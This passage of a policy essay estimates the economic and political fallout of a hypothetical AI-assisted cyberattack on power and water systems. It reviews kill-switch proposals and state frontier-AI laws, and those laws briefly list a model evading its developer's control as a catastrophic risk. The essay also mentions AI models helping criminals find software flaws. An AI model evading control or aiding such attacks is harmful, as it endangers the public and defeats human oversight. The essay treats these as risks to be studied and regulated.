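The number of deaths doesn't explain which reactions spread to the rest of the industry. The Hugging Face and Grok incidents had the widest effects, and neither involved any deaths.

The better explanation may be that an accident has wider effects when people expect the same failure elsewhere. After the Cruise accident, officials and passengers could point to a rival with a different record on the same streets. After the Hugging Face incident, rivals looked for the same problem and found it. This may also explain why the Hatfield rail crash had wider effects than the one at Eschede.

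The response also seems to depend on what officials are able to do. California could suspend one company's permits, so it did not need a new law. No equivalent permit existed for testing AI models, so Congress had to start from nothing. Europe could ban nudification tools quickly because the harm was easy to define and almost nobody would defend the tools. In the Minab case, by contrast, the facts are disputed, the evidence is mostly secret, and the government that would have to act is also the customer.

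These explanations are little more than guesses. We can't tell which are right from five well-known cases, because the cases differ in almost every other way, and incidents become well known partly because people react to them. Nobody has put a monetary figure on the secondary costs of any of the five, apart from losses that companies reported for other reasons. A better test would start from a full list such as the AIAAIC repository, add the number of people harmed in each incident, and record what happened to companies that weren't involved, as researchers have done for airlines after crashes.

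## How an AI mass-casualty event would spread its effects

No investigation has yet shown that an AI model caused many deaths. Any account of how the effects of such a disaster would spread is therefore a projection from accidents in other industries and from milder AI failures.

Suppose a criminal group uses an AI model to find an unknown flaw in the control software of electricity and water companies. During a heatwave, the group cuts off power and water to five million people for three days while it waits for a ransom. A hundred people die, mostly from heat or because medical equipment in their homes stops working. At $10 million per death, the deaths count as a loss of $1 billion. If each person cut off loses an average of $100 a day because shops, offices and factories can't work, the outage also causes $1.5 billion of event-imposed losses, which would be the same if the criminals had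 caused the outage without AI.

The society-imposed losses are much harder to predict. They depend on whether people blame AI, what they think the attack shows about other models, how officials first respond, which users lose the service as a result, and what those users turn to instead.

### Whether people blame AI

At first the attack wouldn't look like an AI accident. Engineers would see that control systems had failed, and then that intruders had broken in. Finding out which tools the intruders used could take weeks, and might be impossible if they ran the model on their own computers. Many people would blame the criminals, the power and water companies, or a foreign government accused of sheltering the group.

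AI's role in a crime can be unclear. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that a hacker from China allegedly used Chinese models, including DeepSeek, to steal the data of tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. The hacker then asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for help finding places to sell the data, so two AI companies could be blamed for different parts of the same crime.

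But much of the public is ready to blame AI. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) reported an NBC News poll in which only 26% of US voters viewed AI positively. Fortune (2026) points out that when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to warn about the technology, there was no public backlash for his warning to build on. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months with a similar warning, which got 142 million views on X, according to Axios' *The AI twilight zone*. By then many Americans disliked AI because of lost jobs, power bills and data centres.

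AI companies have also told people to expect a disaster. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* notes that the nuclear industry always played down its risks, while AI executives advertise theirs. In theory, an expected attack should have less signal value than a surprise, because it changes beliefs less. But it would also make the companies look reckless for carrying on despite foreseeing the danger. The second effect would probably be stronger, since people tend to react more to hazards they think were badly managed.

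### What the attack shows about other models

How much officials can learn about other models from the attack depends on how the criminals chose theirs. Suppose there are ten leading models, and officials think there is a 20% chance that all ten would help with such an attack and an 80% chance that only one would. If the criminals picked a model at random and it helped them, the chance that all ten would help rises to 71% by Bayes' rule. But if they were willing to try all ten until one helped, they would have succeeded either way, so their success alone leaves the chance at 20%. Records showing that other models had refused would rule out the possibility that all ten would help. Investigators would therefore need records from every developer, not just the one whose model the criminals used.

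The attack might also reveal more about the security of power and water companies than about AI. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, quotes Georgetown University researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer as saying that vulnerable systems are now so easy to find that an AI can discover them by accident. If so, repairing those systems would be more useful than suspending one model, which would leave them open to the next attacker.

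### From the first order to the replacement

Officials would probably have to act before they had these records. They could act quickly, as the US government did when it made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act would also require developers to be able to slow a model's service, which might be enough to hinder an attacker while sparing most customers.

If investigators traced the attack to one company's model, officials would probably suspend only that company at first, as California did with Cruise. They would be more likely to suspend every leading model if they couldn't identify the one responsible or feared that others had the same weakness.

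If officials suspended one developer, most of its customers could move to rivals, although the rivals might lack the computers to serve everyone and some customers would need to rebuild their software. The rivals would then gain much of what the suspended company lost. If officials suspended all the leading models, customers would have no equivalent service, so the losses would be much larger and gains elsewhere would offset very few of them.

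A general suspension could also leave the power companies less safe. Curi reports that most cybersecurity professionals see AI as the only way to counter attacks that use freely downloadable models. Engineers might lose their best tools while still checking whether other power stations had the same flaw. Officials could exempt these engineers but would need a quick way to decide who qualified.

Some users would go back to older software or human workers, while others would download a model and run it themselves. The work might be slower or contain more mistakes, and no developer could monitor how people used the downloaded models. Any resulting injuries or crimes would be substitution harm, like the deaths from coal smoke after Germany closed its reactors. Criminals who already had a downloaded model would lose little. Some users might gain, because a person may notice an error that an AI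 system would have missed.

### What differs from nuclear power

Copies of an AI model are identical, so they share any flaw. This enlarges the initial effects, because officials can't treat any copy as safe. Reactors of the same design can share a flaw too, but inspectors can examine each plant separately. On the other hand, an AI developer can correct every copy it hosts with one update, while US utilities took years to modify their reactors after Three Mile Island.

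It may be hard to prove that an update has worked. A safety case is a structured argument that something is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges that such a case is hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. A regulator who couldn't tell whether the danger had gone might keep a suspension in place much longer than the repair required.

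The small number of suppliers also enlarges the effects. If one developer serves 40% of the businesses that use AI, suspending that developer interrupts work at all of those businesses at once. Closing one utility's reactors would not have caused such an interruption, because many utilities owned reactors, and other power stations could supply their customers. But officials can supervise a few companies more easily than many, which could help them keep a suspension order narrow.

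Downloadable models limit both the harm and the benefits of a shutdown. Officials can close a reactor, but they can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied, so some of the service would continue whatever they ordered. If the criminals had used a downloaded model, the danger would continue too.

Other industries' dependence on AI raises the cost of each day without it, but also makes a long suspension less likely. Curi reports that disaster planners at AI companies expect a shutdown to be difficult because slowing the construction of AI infrastructure could badly hurt an already fragile economy. Kennedy (2026) reports in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* that Anthropic alone has committed to $1 trillion of infrastructure spending. It is unclear whether the higher cost per day or the shorter suspension would matter more.

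Fear of falling behind rival countries would probably also limit any suspension. A government that closes its reactors can burn coal or import power, but one that suspends its best AI models may worry that a rival will gain a lasting military or economic lead. Hinton told Kennedy he was not convinced that companies should carry on in case China gets there first. Senator Ted Cruz strongly supports beating China in AI, but in September he called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed. Rivalry may therefore be a stronger obstacle to a long shutdown than to new safety rules. If rival countries feared a similar attack, they might agree to suspend their models together.

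A 90-day suspension could also take up a much larger share of an AI model's working life than of a reactor's. The reactor would lose less than 1% of 40 years, while the model may have only a few months before a better one replaces it. The developer could lose much of the income it expected from that model. But this would mainly be a loss to the developer's owners, since customers could use the next model when the suspension ended.

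### Forecasts of a revolt

Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford University, has warned that a disaster could end public interest in AI. He compared such a disaster to the 1937 fire that destroyed the airship Hindenburg. He told *The Guardian* in February 2026 that airships were "a dead technology from that point on" (quoted in Landymore, *Oxford Researcher Warns That AI Is Heading for a Hindenburg-Style Disaster*). His examples include a deadly software update for self-driving cars and a bad AI decision that brings down a major company. RNZ's *Oxford professor's AI disaster warning* (2026) adds an AI-driven breach of airline systems and reports his prediction that commercial pressure will lead to such a disaster.

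The Hindenburg is a poor guide to how long an AI shutdown would last. Aeroplanes began regular passenger flights across the Atlantic only two years later and might soon have replaced airships anyway, so it is hard to know how much of airships' decline the fire caused. People around the world also saw film of the fire, whereas deaths from heat in a hundred separate homes would be much harder to show.

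flyingpenguin's *The Hindenburg of AI Crashes Every Day, and Nobody Cares*, a blog post, objects that AI already fails constantly without causing a reaction. Few recorded AI incidents have indeed led to new laws, but most were far less serious than a blackout that killed 100 people.

Hinton prefers a comparison with Chernobyl. "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl," he told *The Guardian* in November 2026, according to *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026). He described an AI-powered attack on an energy system that disables power grids or the world's financial system for a long time, and did not necessarily mean a nuclear accident. He thought that the world could recover and that other leaders, though not President Trump, would take notice. His forecast is much milder than Wooldridge's, and the nuclear industry survived Chernobyl.

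Tangermann's *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event* cites a report in *The Economist* that industry leaders fear a catastrophe would turn the public against AI. Curi reports that by October 2026, executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately planning for a public and political revolt. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off banking, internet access or even power and water. Many industry insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI said it did not treat its scenarios as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.

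Before November's elections, the planners assumed that Democrats would gain power and quickly try to shut down AI after a disaster. But they expected obstacles, including the economic cost, downloadable models, many Congress members' limited knowledge of AI, and disagreement among Democrats about what to do. Some Democrats want a pause or a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Members of both parties and some companies support requiring a kill switch, although experts doubt that anyone could turn off every AI system.

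One Democratic aide told Curi that politicians can put their differences aside in a crisis, as they did during the Covid-19 pandemic and the 2008 financial crisis. But much of that cooperation went into keeping businesses open, and Congress might find it harder to agree on closing an industry than on rescuing one.

Political Wire's *AI Companies Plot ‘Day After’ Scenarios for Public Revolt* (2026) predicts that once Americans associate AI with infrastructure collapse, no preparation will save AI companies from being broken up. It gives no argument for this. Unlike a shutdown, a break-up could let the services continue under new owners, and society might even gain from more competition.

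A public revolt would more likely lead to a short suspension of one developer, followed by years of stricter rules, than to a long shutdown. But no AI company has yet had to answer for 100 deaths in a blackout, so putting the chance of a general suspension as high as 30% would not be absurd.

### Putting a price on the reaction

A small event tree can show the scenario's possible costs. All the numbers are invented. "Frontier models" means the most capable models from any developer.

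| Official response | Chance | Length | Cost per day | Total cost | Expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One developer suspended | 60% | 30 days | $0.1 billion | $3 billion | $1.8 billion |
| All frontier models suspended | 30% | 90 days | $1 billion | $90 billion | $27 billion |
| No suspension | 10% | – | – | $0 | $0 |
| Total | 100% | | | | $28.8 billion |

The expected cost of the suspensions is almost 29 times the $1 billion for the deaths, and 94% of it comes from the less likely suspension. The daily cost of $1 billion represents society's net loss, not the developers' lost sales. Over a year, it would come to $365 billion, or a little over 1% of US output.

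Changing the inputs makes a very large difference:

| Change | Expected cost of suspensions |
| --- | --- |
| None | $28.8 billion |
| A general suspension has a 5% chance, not 30% | $6.3 billion |
| A general suspension lasts 14 days, not 90 | $6.0 billion |
| A general suspension costs $0.3 billion a day, not $1 billion | $9.9 billion |
| All three of these reductions | $2.0 billion |
| All three, and switching to rivals avoids 80% of the cost of suspending one developer | $0.6 billion |
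| A general suspension lasts a year, with no other changes | $111.3 billion |

The reaction could therefore cost less than the deaths or more than 100 times as much. It would be most useful to investigate how likely a general suspension is and how long it would last, since both greatly affect the total and there is little evidence about either.

The estimate also leaves out permanent rules, which could cost more than a suspension in the long run. For example, OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20% extra computing power (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). An industry-wide rule that cost only $50 million a day would match the cost of the 90-day suspension in about five years. Some developers would probably have introduced such monitoring anyway.

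An analyst should also subtract the harm that a suspension prevents. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a second, identical attack during the 90 days, and a general suspension halves it. Each attack costs $2.5 billion in deaths and lost output, so the suspension saves $250 million on average, less than 1% of the $90 billion it costs.

The suspension could still be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a much larger disaster. Suppose AI models could help someone start a pandemic that would kill a million people. At $10 million per death, the loss would be $10 trillion, so reducing the chance of that pandemic by 0.9 percentage points would offset the general suspension's full $90 billion cost. If the reduction were only 0.5 points, the general suspension would have a net cost of $40 billion, and the expected cost of the reaction would fall from $28.8 billion to $13.8 billion. If the reduction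 were one point, the reaction would produce an expected gain of $1.2 billion.

These savings depend on someone using the 90 days well. If developers brought back the same models without better safeguards, the suspension might only postpone the larger disaster. It would also save less if people planning to start a pandemic could use a downloaded model instead.

The number of deaths might have very little influence on the reaction. If more people had had backup batteries for their medical equipment, the same attack might have killed ten people instead of 100, but the blackout would have been just as frightening, and officials might well have made the same decisions. With 100 deaths, the total for the deaths and suspensions is $29.8 billion, which a power weight with an exponent of about 1.74 would match. With ten deaths, the total would still be $28.9 billion, but the same weight would give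 only about $0.55 billion.

### Whether a disaster would lead to better rules

Some people hope that a limited disaster would make governments act before a worse one. Hinton said his AI Chernobyl "may be enough to make people really pay attention". The August article from Lieu's office similarly calls the AI break-ins of 2026 warning shots and asks for mandatory standards. It also describes a proposed AI Incident Reporting Act, which would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches to the Commerce Department. The department would have 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious incidents.

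Three Mile Island provides some support for this hope, since US reactors ran more reliably after the industry and its regulator responded to the accident. But in that case the industry could identify specific faults in equipment and training. After an AI-assisted attack, people might disagree about whether the cause was a model's weak safeguards, a developer's carelessness or the power companies' old software. Misidentifying the cause could lead to the wrong law, as Klonick feared after the Hugging Face incident.

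AI companies might also influence the response. According to Curi, executives know that regulation has no chance of passing now, but they want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after a catastrophe. Rules prepared calmly may be better than rules written in a panic, but they may also be weaker than the public would want if only the companies have a draft ready.

The benefit depends on how much the blackout changes what governments do. Suppose there is a 5% chance of an AI disaster that kills a million people, and good rules would reduce it to 4%, saving 10,000 lives on average. If the blackout raised the chance of a government adopting those rules from 30% to 50%, it would save 2,000 lives on average, 20 times the 100 it killed. If it raised the chance only to 31%, it would save 100 lives on average, just enough to offset the deaths.

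If the blackout led to useless rules, or pushed development to less careful companies, it would save nobody and might cause more deaths later. Even if it led to rules that saved lives, the blackout would not be desirable, because a government could adopt the same rules without waiting for 100 people to die.

### What counts as a catastrophe

California's SB 53, as set out in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk mainly by direct harm. The risk must be that a frontier model will contribute materially to one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The model must also do one of the following:

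- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The hypothetical blackout easily exceeds the California definition's threshold of 50 people, but it might not qualify because human criminals directed the attack. Under the definition, it is enough for a model to help a person with a biological weapon, but not with a cyberattack. The blackout would be much more likely to qualify if the criminals had given the model a general goal and let it run the attack alone. The definition also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, so a smaller downloadable model could fall outside it regardless of the harm it caused.

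This affects how quickly officials learn what happened. California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If the blackout didn't meet the definition, the developer might not have to report it under this law. Reports are exempt from the state's public records law, which could protect other power stations from copycat attacks but could also make people suspect that officials were hiding something.

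New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now has almost the same definition. Illinois's is virtually identical too, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's amended text, the State Senate's *S. 8828*, gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. It also preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, so the dispute over blame could continue in court.

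These definitions cover few secondary consequences. Damage to property, including intangible property, can push an incident over the $1 billion limit, but both the California and New York texts exclude falls in share value, so a brief market panic would not count as a catastrophe. Wages lost during a blackout, or the cost of suspending every frontier model, would not obviously count as damage to property either. Earlier versions of both laws required about 100 casualties, more than the current texts do, but referred to damage to "rights in money or property", which might have covered more financial losses.

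The laws also give no extra weight to larger disasters. An incident that kills 51 people qualifies in the same way as one that kills 5,000. The threshold determines which risks a developer must assess and report, not how much it should spend to prevent them.

Company frameworks can use different tests. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A model can therefore reach this level before it has harmed anyone. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach it.

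OpenAI's April 2025 framework separately defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The blackout's 100 deaths would be far below the first threshold. Economic damage is broader than property damage and could include output lost during a blackout, but even a general suspension costing $90 billion would be below the second. According to Constantin, OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so this definition may have changed.

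### When nobody is left to react

Secondary consequences can't keep growing with the death toll indefinitely, because they depend on surviving customers to boycott products and surviving governments to write new rules. If AI killed everyone, there would be no distrust or lost business afterwards, and the entire loss would come from the deaths.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, including about 20% from Elon Musk and 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hinton has put it at 10–20%, but said that anyone who gives such a probability is making a wild guess.

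A disaster that killed a tenth of the population would fall between the blackout and extinction. Event-imposed losses could be enormous, because hospitals, farms and power stations would lack the people to run them. Society-imposed losses might matter much less, since survivors without food or clean water would have more urgent concerns than boycotting AI companies. Someone who wants to give human extinction extra weight therefore can't appeal to the harm from public reaction and needs another reason, such as the loss of future generations.
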